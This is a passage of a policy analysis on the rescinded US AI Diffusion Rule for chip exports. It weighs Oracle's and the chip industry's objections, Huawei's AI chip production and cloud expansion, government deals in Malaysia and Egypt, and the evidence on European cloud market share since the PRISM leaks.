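Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, the US software and cloud company, made the fullest version of the argument in three blog posts. He attacked drafts of the rule in the first two and the published rule in the third. His argument has four steps: buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, China will subsidise the chips, the excluded countries will form a market of their own, and Huawei's success in African telecoms shows what will happen in that market.

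Many AI calculations can run side by side. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) concluded that a buyer who cannot get the best chip can match it with a larger number of worse ones, and named this "Mario's Law" after the video games that graphics chips were once used for. The principle is broadly right, and US regulators rely on it when they add up TPP across a cluster. It leaves out the cost of extra electricity, networking and engineering, but a government that badly wants its own cluster might pay.

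Even if weaker chips can be added up to match stronger ones, their supplier has to ship more of them to fill the same order, so a shortage hurts it more. By TPP, it takes nearly seven of Nvidia's H20s to match one H100. The H20 is also a problem for Glueck's argument because the AI Diffusion Rule did not limit it. A tier 2 country at its limit could still have bought as many H20s as Nvidia would sell. Goodrich expected developing countries that did not want to deal with licences to do this. If weaker chips can be added up, buyers who could not get restricted American chips in early 2025 would naturally have turned to the American chips that were not restricted.

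The third post, *America Last* (Glueck, 2025), added the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, and Glueck took the company's reported use of lower-performance chips as confirmation of Mario's Law. DeepSeek did show that skilled engineers can get a lot out of limited hardware. But it trained on Nvidia chips, so its success is little evidence of whether Chinese factories could equip data centers in Brazil or India. It does support Glueck's narrower worry that foreign customers might choose Chinese models and then rent Chinese clouds to run them.

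Glueck expected Beijing to subsidise cheap exports, and cited news reports of a $48 billion national chip fund and a further fund in Shanghai. China is clearly willing to spend, and subsidies can lower a chip's price quickly. But building working factories takes years, particularly when US and allied controls keep the best chip-making machines out of China.

In the third post, Glueck made a better version of this step, arguing that unmet demand abroad would bring Chinese chip makers so much capital that Beijing would no longer need to subsidise them directly. A guaranteed export market could help an industry grow, and a rule might in this way create a rival that did not exist when officials wrote it. But this argument is about the late 2020s, while Glueck warns in the posts of an immediate loss.

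Glueck predicted that the countries left out of tier 1 would form their own market and join a club run by the Chinese Communist Party. The third post supports this with arithmetic. A universally approved operator could put up to 25 percent of its computing power in tier 2 but no more than 7 percent in any one country, which is enough to reach the limit in about 3.6 countries. Glueck concluded that the limits shrank 143 countries to "three and a half".

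That would be true only if an operator filled each country to its 7 percent limit before moving on to the next, which the rule did not require. An operator could put 1 percent in each of 25 countries, or half a percent in each of 50. The 7 percent limit was also large. For a company with computing power equal to a million H100s, it would be 70,000 H100s, more than a tier 2 country's whole allowance under ordinary licences.

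Tier 2 also doesn't seem to be a bloc. India, Israel and Poland have strong reasons not to depend on Chinese data centers, whatever they think of the US limits. Glueck's complaint that the rule put Israel in the same group as Yemen is fair, but it also weakens the prediction, because countries with so little in common are unlikely to make the same choice.

Glueck's precedent is Huawei's sale of cheap, subsidised telephone networks in Africa, where he says the United States handed over the entire continent. That is an exaggeration, since the European companies Ericsson and Nokia also sell networks there. More importantly, Huawei won those contracts on price and financing, and no US export limit had turned the customers away. Huawei also had equipment to ship in volume. Phone networks follow common technical standards, while most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips and needs reworking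 to run on Huawei's. The precedent does show that Chinese companies will serve poorer markets that Western ones neglect, and that customers rarely remove infrastructure once they have it.

### Did the rule shrink the market by 80 percent?

In the second post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) claimed that the rule had managed to "shrink the global chip market for U.S. firms by 80 percent" and give it to the Chinese. A footnote cites one *Wall Street Journal* article, but Glueck shows no calculation and does not say whether the 80 percent refers to sales, countries or something else.

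The 80 percent claim is wrong by a wide margin if it refers to sales. It is close to the share of countries in tier 2, about 140 out of some 185, but most of the chips were going elsewhere. Patel and colleagues, who track individual data centers, found that tier 1 had most of the existing and planned AI capacity outside China, mainly in the United States. So even if US chip firms had lost every tier 2 sale, they would have lost less than half the market still open to them. The major US clouds had more than 75 percent of their AI computing power in tier 1, so their loss would have been below a quarter. Some tier 2 sales would also have continued through the four routes.

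A smaller loss is plausible. Patel argued on ChinaTalk that Nvidia could not redirect every refused chip to a Western buyer, because the West did not have enough data centers to put them in. The written analysis, however, suggests that the rule might not meaningfully reduce total shipments, although it predicts that Nvidia would suffer in the medium term.

The rule was meant to end some of the business that was at risk. Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centers within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel attributed much of the demand to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies, and he named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle. A lost ByteDance contract would have served the rule's purpose, at least if ByteDance could not get the same computing power elsewhere.

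### Where Oracle had a point

Glueck's criticism of the rule's design was stronger. An operator's foreign allowance was a percentage of its total computing power, so a company that installed more chips in Texas could install more in Malaysia. If 70,000 chips in Malaysia are dangerous, owning a million more in the United States does not make them safer. The percentages make sense only as a way to keep the industry centered in the United States, which was one of BIS's aims but separate from its aim of keeping chips away from China.

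The security standard was also confusing. Glueck pointed out that one of its controls required data centers to be on US soil or under US jurisdiction, and concluded that no foreign site could comply. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, because the approval was for foreign data centers and the rule required only security "consistent with" the standard. But a company about to spend billions would want written confirmation that a foreign site could qualify.

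Glueck was less convincing on why cloud chips needed no such controls. He wrote that US providers know exactly where their chips are and how customers use them. A year earlier, ITIF had opposed the identity proposal by saying that cloud providers generally cannot see what their customers do. Both could be partly true, since providers know their largest customers well but know very little about their smallest ones. But even when a provider knows where a chip is, a Chinese company can use it from Beijing.

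### Chip makers and cloud companies wanted different things

Nearly the whole industry opposed the rule, which made it look like a common cause. The companies' interests differed a good deal.

Chip makers wanted as many buyers as possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, told BIS in April 2025 that the rule would push foreign customers to other suppliers "even if those alternatives are less advanced and secure". Its evidence was two newspaper articles, one about Alibaba's cloud offering new AI tools abroad and the other about Huawei opening a data center in Egypt. The articles show that Chinese clouds were looking for customers, but not that they gained any because of the rule, and the Huawei article appeared eight months before the rule existed.

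The association was more persuasive on how companies would behave under a limit. An exporter that expected a country's allowance to run out would apply early and ask for more than it needed, partly to block competitors. The allowance also took no account of population. India and Luxembourg each got 50,000 H100s, or one for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 13 Luxembourgers. A large country would therefore feel the limit long before a small one. (The association also complained that more than twenty NATO allies were in tier 2; the correct number is 19.)

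Unlike Oracle, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a test that could have settled the argument. It wanted any future control to be based on a "verifiable assessment" of whether foreign products of similar quality were available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. This is effectively the foreign-availability standard, but the association did not try to show that Chinese chips met it.

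When the rule came out, Nvidia similarly argued in a public statement that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat, and that it would cover even gaming chips. Heim replied on ChinaTalk that gamers in tier 2 had nothing to worry about. Each was right in a sense, because the new worldwide licence requirement did cover powerful gaming chips, but BIS exempted chips that makers do not design or market for data centers, unless the buyer was in tier 3.

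The rule had advantages for the biggest US clouds. With universal approval, Microsoft, Google or Amazon could replace many separate licences with one. Their local competitors would have to seek approval country by country, and many might fail. Patel and colleagues called the rule regulatory capture by those three companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association agreed that the scheme seemed designed to create a "global oligopoly". Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, gave the example of Brunei, which might have to rent from Amazon instead of building its own cloud with Nvidia's help.

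In that example, the rule moves a customer towards a US cloud. Nvidia loses a sale to Brunei, but Amazon gains a customer and needs chips to serve it. The industry's warnings about customer diversion omit this effect, which might have been more common than diversion to foreign providers among small countries without strong views on digital sovereignty.

Microsoft nevertheless objected to the numerical limits on tier 2. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to drop them but keep the security standards, and warned that customers in tier 2 countries would otherwise turn to China, as many had for 5G phone networks. Microsoft asked for less than Oracle, which wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again. The difference fits the companies' positions. Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would bring it right up to the 7 percent limit,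 while Oracle was already far over the limits. High security standards would also have been easier for Microsoft to meet than for a small competitor.

A company's argument can be true even when it serves the company's interests, but that self-interest is a reason to look for statements that could hurt the company. Goodrich suggested watching what companies told their shareholders, because some had previously called a regulation catastrophic in public and then assured investors that it would have no effect. When he spoke, just after the rule came out, he had seen no warnings to shareholders about it.

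### The defenders' reply

Heim and Goodrich argued that in early 2025, refused customers who looked elsewhere would find no alternative, because China could not make enough AI chips for its own companies, let alone for export. Goodrich said on ChinaTalk that nobody had found a large data center outside China filled with Chinese-made AI chips. Heim had searched a database of about 700 AI systems, 260 of which listed their hardware, and found two trained on Huawei's chips.

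This evidence is better than anything in Glueck's posts, but it proves less than it seems to. Before the rule, buyers in Brazil or Thailand could get Nvidia chips, so the absence of Huawei data centers there mainly shows that they preferred Nvidia when they had the choice, not what they would do without it. The shortage inside China is stronger evidence, because a factory that cannot fill orders from Tencent and Baidu will struggle to supply buyers in São Paulo. Goodrich added that few companies outside the United States and China had engineers who could move their software to Huawei's system.

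The defenders also argued that US clouds still had plenty of room to grow abroad. Heim thought officials must have chosen the percentage limits knowing that the industry was already well within them, and the SemiAnalysis figures largely support this. The major US clouds had well over half their AI computing power at home and expected to keep it there for several years. Oracle was the exception among the companies that Patel and colleagues named, which may help explain why it objected the most loudly.

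Heim and Goodrich were not neutral, since both worked with RAND, which Glueck suspected was one source of the rule's numbers. But they were open about how their argument could fail. Heim thought it was most likely to go wrong if officials assumed that Chinese supply would never be a threat because it was not one then, and he wanted intelligence agencies to keep checking. Goodrich called the policy a "house of cards" that would fall if controls on chip-making machines failed. He also thought China might use American H20s at home and send a few of its own chips to showcase projects abroad, then claim that the rule was backfiring. Testing that claim would require looking at the total number of chips China exported, because a single Huawei data center in a friendly capital would prove little.

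Supply figures cannot settle a deeper disagreement over Washington's ability to cut off foreign users. Heim saw an advantage in having them rent American computing power instead of owning chips, because Washington could then end their access if necessary. To a foreign government, that is a good reason to want another supplier. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised the commercial side of this concern, warning that the rule would mark the United States as an unreliable source. Cautious customers will spend more to avoid the threat of a cut-off as it becomes more useful to Washington, even if avoiding it takes ten years.

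### Why BIS gave the rule up

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. BIS said a notice in the Federal Register would make the rescission formal.

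BIS's reasons for cancelling the rule were close to industry's. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-rate. Neither the announcement nor the rule it was cancelling included an estimate of lost sales or departing customers, or an assessment of what Chinese suppliers could deliver.

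Industry's arguments probably did little to change the government's mind. The Trump administration had already declared in January that burdensome AI rules would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership, and the Semiconductor Industry Association quoted those words in its April appeal to the administration. BIS also announced the rescission before the public comment period ended, so it could not have considered all the comments first. The rescission shows that the new administration agreed with the companies, but it is not evidence that they were right.

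On the same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. Officials evidently did not think more American supply alone would keep customers away from Huawei.

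## Could Chinese clouds take the customers?

Whether a Chinese cloud could replace a US provider for a Kenyan bank or a Malaysian ministry depends on what the customer wants to run.

A web shop or a payroll system runs on ordinary processors and disks, which are easy to get. Training a large AI model, or running one for millions of users, takes thousands of specialised chips. Goodrich said on ChinaTalk that engineers also design the buildings differently, with far more cooling for AI. The 2024 identity proposal covered both kinds of computing, while the AI Diffusion Rule limited only AI chips. Chinese clouds could therefore be a real alternative for a customer who dislikes an identity check, but a poor one for a country that has reached its chip limit.

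### Ordinary cloud services

Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent already sell ordinary cloud services abroad. Alibaba publishes the most about its market position. *Alibaba Maintains Leading Position by Revenue as Asia Pacific's Largest Cloud Provider* (2026), an Alibaba Cloud press release based on data from the research firm Gartner, puts Alibaba's share of infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) revenue in Asia-Pacific at 22.5 percent in 2025, up from 20.8 percent in 2024. The region appears to include mainland China, where Alibaba leads and US clouds hardly compete, so the figure is weak evidence about customers outside China and the US.

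Rankings by country are more useful. According to Context.ph's *Alibaba Cloud leads Asia Pacific cloud market, report says*, Alibaba came second in Malaysia and Indonesia in 2025 and rose to third in Singapore, where it at least doubled in size. Worldwide it came fourth, with 7.7 percent of the market. Rankings don't show how far a company is behind the leader, though. Some of the growth in Singapore also probably came from Chinese companies that run their foreign business there and already used Alibaba, so US clouds didn't lose those customers.

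US clouds can also lose share while they grow. Gartner's figures imply that the global IaaS market was about $230 billion in 2025, $45 billion more than in 2024.

Chinese clouds began expanding in Southeast Asia well before the US rules. The Asia Business Daily's *China Attacks U.S. Leadership in Southeast Asia Cloud Market*, from early 2023, describes Huawei serving government agencies in Thailand and Malaysia a year before Commerce published its identity proposal. In August 2026, Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* found Chinese clouds and data center operators building in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This expansion shows that customers have alternatives to US providers, but it is poor evidence that US rules cause them to switch, because no US provider has yet had to run the proposed checks.

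Elsewhere, the evidence shows where Chinese companies have opened data centers but not their share of revenue. Huawei opened a cloud region, or group of data centers, in Egypt in 2024, according to the South African magazine ITWeb Brainstorm, and Alibaba entered South Africa in 2023 through BCX, a local company that sells Alibaba's cloud software as its own service. Both companies have data centers in the Gulf and Mexico, and Huawei also has them in Brazil and Chile. Fierce Network's *China's cloud and AI giants build a parallel tech universe* predicts that the Middle East, Latin America and Asia-Pacific will be the contested markets, while US clouds will keep their lead at home and in Europe.

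Many customers who try a Chinese cloud will not leave their American one. *Navigating The Geopolitical Cloud*, from the research firm Forrester, describes Southeast Asian companies that combine local, US and Chinese providers, partly because they are unsure what the US government will do next. That supports the industry's view that US policy affects buying decisions. But a company that adds Huawei as a precaution and keeps most of its systems at Amazon is a much smaller loss to US providers than one that leaves.

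### Would the customer escape an identity check?

Chinese law is stricter about identity than American law. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to obtain a user's real identity before providing services such as internet access or domain registration. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have therefore asked foreigners who want servers in mainland China to complete "real-name" registration, usually with a passport or business licence.

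Chinese providers have generally asked for less identification outside the mainland. A foreigner renting an Alibaba server in Singapore could normally open an account with an email address, a phone number and a payment method, which is close to what US providers told the Commerce Department they collected in 2021. A customer avoiding a US identity check might therefore benefit from renting in Singapore, though not in Shanghai, at least until the provider became suspicious or local law required more.

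i2Coalition's argument about easier sign-up thus holds for Chinese data centers abroad. ITIF's argument about fear of government access fits them badly. China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, so a customer who leaves Microsoft to keep its data from a foreign government would be making an odd choice in Alibaba. The customers most likely to move are those who object to the paperwork and do not much mind which government could see their files. NSTAC heard that such customers are more common in emerging markets. Many of them are probably small.

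### How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. The research organisation Epoch AI has compared its output with Nvidia's.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's computing power comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts the figure at 4 percent, although it assumes that Huawei makes two million chips. The article argues for keeping export controls, so the think tank has a reason to stress the gap, but it chose generous assumptions about Huawei.

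Epoch's estimate may be too high. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported that Huawei aimed to make up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, in 2026. Huawei's recent chips contain two dies each, so that would be enough for only about 800,000 chips.

China is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that Chinese processor production would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year. Chinese companies relied on more than ten million foreign memory stacks that they bought before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while half of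 the total use slower memory.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. It also could not respond quickly to a surge in foreign orders. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, compared with three for a similar chip in Taiwan, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

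Huawei might still be able to supply third-country customers even if it makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, because most of them want only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Huawei's output in 2026 alone would be 17 times a tier 2 country's three-year allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule (about 50,000 H100s). Defenders of the controls must therefore also argue that few of these chips will leave China.

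The evidence for that premise is strong in 2026. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, told journalists that supply fell far short of Chinese demand and that the company had no plan for a full expansion abroad, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) had drawn the same conclusion in the American hardware press a few weeks earlier. Huawei's older flagship, the 910C, had sold out in China by August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026).

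Prices also suggest strong demand for Huawei's chips within China, and they are harder to explain as public relations. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent. It also reports that DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of these chips in one data center in Inner Mongolia, half as many as Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. With such customers at home, Huawei gives up money it could earn there when it ships chips to Cairo.

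Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory and have the same eager buyers. US policy adds to those buyers. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) links the three companies' new spending plans partly to tighter limits on remote access to Nvidia chips. Rules that cut restricted customers off from American computing power therefore leave fewer Chinese chips for everyone else, at least until Chinese factories catch up with demand.

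Chinese clouds may take the customers around the end of the decade. Epoch calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. If Huawei exported a tenth of that, it would be a substantial supplier outside China, even with Nvidia far ahead.

### Renting instead of exporting

Huawei can also serve foreign customers without selling them chips. On 30 November 2026 it opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers overseas, two months after the Chinese launch, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Earlier that month, Huawei and several partners started a cluster in southern China intended for foreign clients, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian article that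 draws on the *South China Morning Post*.

The cluster cost about $150 million. Epoch assumes a 950DT costs around $20,000, so even if the whole sum went on chips, it would have bought 7,500, equal to fewer than 4,000 H100s. That is enough to run a popular AI service but far below what the largest AI companies use for training. Customers must also be willing to send their data to China, which rules out most governments that want AI computing for digital sovereignty.

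With these launches, a start-up that needs a few hundred AI chips for a month now has a Chinese option, though nobody outside Huawei knows how much capacity the company has set aside for foreigners. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the US National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, said in Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* that the alternative to US AI chips is "no AI chips". He is still right about a cloud company that wants 50,000 of them.

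### Can more chips make up for weaker ones?

Measured by TPP, Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 does 13.5 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and the Ascend 950 does two quadrillion, so it takes nearly seven Ascend 950s to match one B300. Epoch expects the gap between the best chips to reach about 17 to 1 in 2027.

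Oracle's argument that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them works better for some tasks than for others. On Epoch's figures, Nvidia's B300 costs about twice as much as Huawei's 950DT but gives 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. It also moves data to and from memory twice as fast, so the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei's chips could therefore be reasonable value for running finished models, which depends mostly on memory speed, but they are much worse value for training.

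Chips working on the same task must constantly exchange results. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that combining weaker chips works well only if this exchange is fast enough. Huawei is good at linking chips this way. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips in 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 in one. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that CloudMatrix did about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as the Nvidia rack of the time but drew about four times the power, so each operation took well over twice the electricity. China has cheap power and can bear that, but a country with an overstretched grid would find it harder.

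A different problem in larger systems is congestion between chips. Huawei's next design joins 8,192 chips, too many for all of them to communicate at full speed at once. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the system. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, but chips in different groups share links that can become congested. The system may come close to the combined performance of its chips if engineers can keep most messages local. Otherwise, many chips will sit idle while they wait. Epoch notes that Huawei has not published the measurements that would show which happens.

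A system with more parts also breaks down more often. According to TechNode, Huawei advertises that its cloud can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. Those features would be useful, but these are Huawei's own claims about a service that foreigners have only just begun to use.

The hardest part of switching for a foreign customer may be reworking its programs for Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A customer with less AI expertise, such as a Malaysian telephone company, is unlikely to do better. Huawei says 5,270 developers use its AI chip software each month, while Nvidia says it has millions of developers.

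But this obstacle is shrinking. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek has since released tools that let programmers use one set of commands for both companies' chips. The chip shortage gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to fix Huawei's software, and foreign customers will benefit without doing the work themselves.

### Governments that considered Huawei

Malaysia has come closer than any other country to choosing Chinese AI chips, and has done so twice. On 19 May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that it would be the first country to use Huawei's Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The trade ministry said the government had not developed or endorsed the project, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. BIS had warned about using those chips only six days before the announcement. The most likely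 explanation for the withdrawal is that Malaysia did not want a quarrel with Washington.

The idea returned in September 2026, when Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei for a $494 million project to give Malaysia more control over national data. The chip under consideration was the 910C, the same model BIS had named. The government had signed nothing, and Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, noted that no foreign government had yet openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

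American limits do not explain well why Malaysia is considering Huawei chips. BIS had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule 16 months earlier, and Malaysia was already full of data centers running Nvidia chips. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia would manage the project, which is meant to keep sensitive government information inside the country, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The government regarded the decision as purely commercial, according to a person familiar with its discussions who is cited in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, Сизов's (2026) account of the Bloomberg story.

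US policy could still have played a part by being unpredictable. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Tom's Hardware that companies planning a data center abroad could not know whether Washington would suddenly cut off the host country. In March 2026, the administration withdrew another planned replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. A cautious government might buy some Huawei chips as insurance in such conditions. This version of industry's argument is more plausible than the one about refused customers, but the cause would be Washington's repeated policy changes more than any particular limit.

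The contested orders are small. In Egypt, for example, Huawei bid in August 2026 to build AI data centers for the government with 2,008 Ascend chips, and the US State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) describes a plan for 1,408 Ascend 950s to train models and 600 more chips, some perhaps older, to run them. The deal would be the first known export of Huawei's best AI chips.

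All 2,008 chips together would equal about 1,000 H100s at most, well under the yearly limit of the AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception. The rule would therefore have let an Egyptian buyer import that much American computing power without a licence, even though industry expected the rule to drive such countries to Huawei.

Competition from Huawei seems to have worked in Egypt's favour. Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in early September and agreed to expand cooperation on AI, but the big technology deal went to the American side, according to Lee (2026) in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. A government that wants a good offer from Nvidia and Microsoft has every reason to publicise talks with Huawei. This is a reason to discount reports that a country is "considering" Chinese chips.

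Huawei had by then tried for more than a year to sell Ascend chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia without success, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026). It is also considering deploying the chips in Latin America, the head of its cloud business there told Patrick (2026) in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

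In the Gulf, buyers chose American chips as soon as they could get enough of them. Bean reports in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* that after President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates made a preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, and Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain agreed to buy from both Nvidia and AMD. If the Emirates' chips were B300s, matching the computing power of one year's order would take about 3.4 million of Huawei's Ascend 950s, more than twice the company's entire output in 2026. The Emirates could not have bought the same computing power from China if Washington had refused the sale.

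### Chinese models on American chips

A foreign customer can run Chinese AI models without using a Chinese cloud or Chinese chips. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Microsoft and Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 on their own clouds within days of its release in January 2025. Later that year, Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen.

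Switching to a Chinese model while staying on a US cloud is much easier than switching clouds, because the data can stay where it is, the chips are available, and the software already works on them. US companies are therefore more likely to lose business this way than through a move to Huawei Cloud, but different companies lose it. A bank that replaces an OpenAI model with Qwen on a Microsoft server stops paying OpenAI for that model but still pays Microsoft, which still needs Nvidia's chips. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, may earn nothing from the switch.

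Switching to a Chinese model with published weights does not in itself take a customer away from a US cloud, and identity checks or chip limits would rarely be the reason for the switch. Customers like these models because they are cheap, adaptable, and can be kept on machines of the customer's choice. Glueck feared that foreigners who picked Chinese models would go on to rent Chinese clouds, but they don't need to when the weights are published.

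Chinese open-weight models also make it easier for customers to leave American clouds later. A company that depends on a closed American model can use it only where the developer allows, but a company that holds its model's weights can run the model on any cloud with enough suitable chips. For now, those chips are nearly always American outside China. If Huawei has large numbers of chips to export by 2030, customers who already run Chinese models will find it easiest to switch.

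## Are European customers leaving US clouds, and are US rules the reason?

Europe is a good place to check whether distrust of the US government drives customers away from American clouds, because analysts have measured the market there for years and Europeans have had several reasons to leave. One came in June 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency collected data from American internet companies.

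### The losses forecast in 2013

Two months later ITIF, the think tank that would warn about identity checks in 2024, published *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* Castro (2013) estimated in it that US cloud providers would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion of foreign revenue from 2014 to 2016. He used a projection that customers outside the United States would spend $113.9 billion on cloud services in 2016, and assumed that US providers would have won 75 percent of it without the leaks. He lowered that share to 65 percent for the low estimate and 55 percent for the high estimate, with smaller reductions in the earlier years.

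Castro's result depends entirely on the size of these cuts, which he based on a survey. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, questioned its members within weeks of the first leaks. Of those living outside the United States, 10 percent had cancelled a project with a US provider and 56 percent said they would be less likely to use one. But a customer who cancels one project may keep others, and people answer differently during a scandal than when a contract comes up for renewal. Castro admitted that the data were thin, and his 20-point cut matches none of the answers he cited.

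Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* put the possible loss at $180 billion, but only about $45 billion of that would have fallen on US cloud providers. Most of the rest was business that non-US clouds and outsourcing companies would lose once customers realised that other governments spied too. The analyst behind the figure called it "probably unrealistic", because most companies valued the services more than they feared surveillance.

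By June 2015 ITIF and Forrester had moved in opposite directions. ITIF now expected losses to "likely far exceed" $35 billion, according to Fortune (2015), but gave no new total. Two weeks later, *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) presented Forrester's first survey of what foreign customers had actually done. The survey implied a three-year loss of $47 billion, nearly all of it at traditional outsourcing companies. Cloud services accounted for just over $500 million, about a fortieth of ITIF's low estimate.

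Most customers had stayed and used more encryption. Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* reports that fewer than a third of non-US companies had moved data away from American partners, while more than 90 percent of those surveyed said the PRISM leak had led to greater use of encryption. A company that encrypts its files and keeps the key itself can leave them on an American server with little fear that anyone there will read them.

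### Market shares since then

Forrester's lower figure also came from a survey, and half of the period it covered was still in the future. Sales are better evidence. Amazon's cloud revenue grew from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016, although it might have grown even faster without the Snowden leaks. Market share at least partly avoids this problem because it compares US providers with rivals in the same growing market.

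European providers' share of the European market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 70 percent by 2025. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2 percent each. These figures begin a year after ITIF's forecast period ended, so they might not show a small, temporary loss for US providers, but they are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of 10 or 20 points.

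European cloud providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. A European provider can therefore report record sales and calls from worried customers without US providers losing any share. Synergy Research Group attributes the US lead to scale. US providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, far more than any European company invests.

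The European share stayed at around 15 percent after Commerce published the 2024 identity proposal and BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. If either had driven away many European customers, some sign should have appeared by mid-2025. Worldwide, the combined share of the three big US providers rose from 61 to 63 percent in the two years to the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*.

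There is less evidence for 2026. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026) counted 66 European suppliers in June but still cited Synergy's market share figure from the year before. *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026), a German trade article on storage and infrastructure, warned that American vendors rarely publish reliable European figures and that the AI boom can hide a shift in their European business. A modest loss in 2026 could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely because Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) still described the three US companies as dominant in late November.

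### What Europeans have moved

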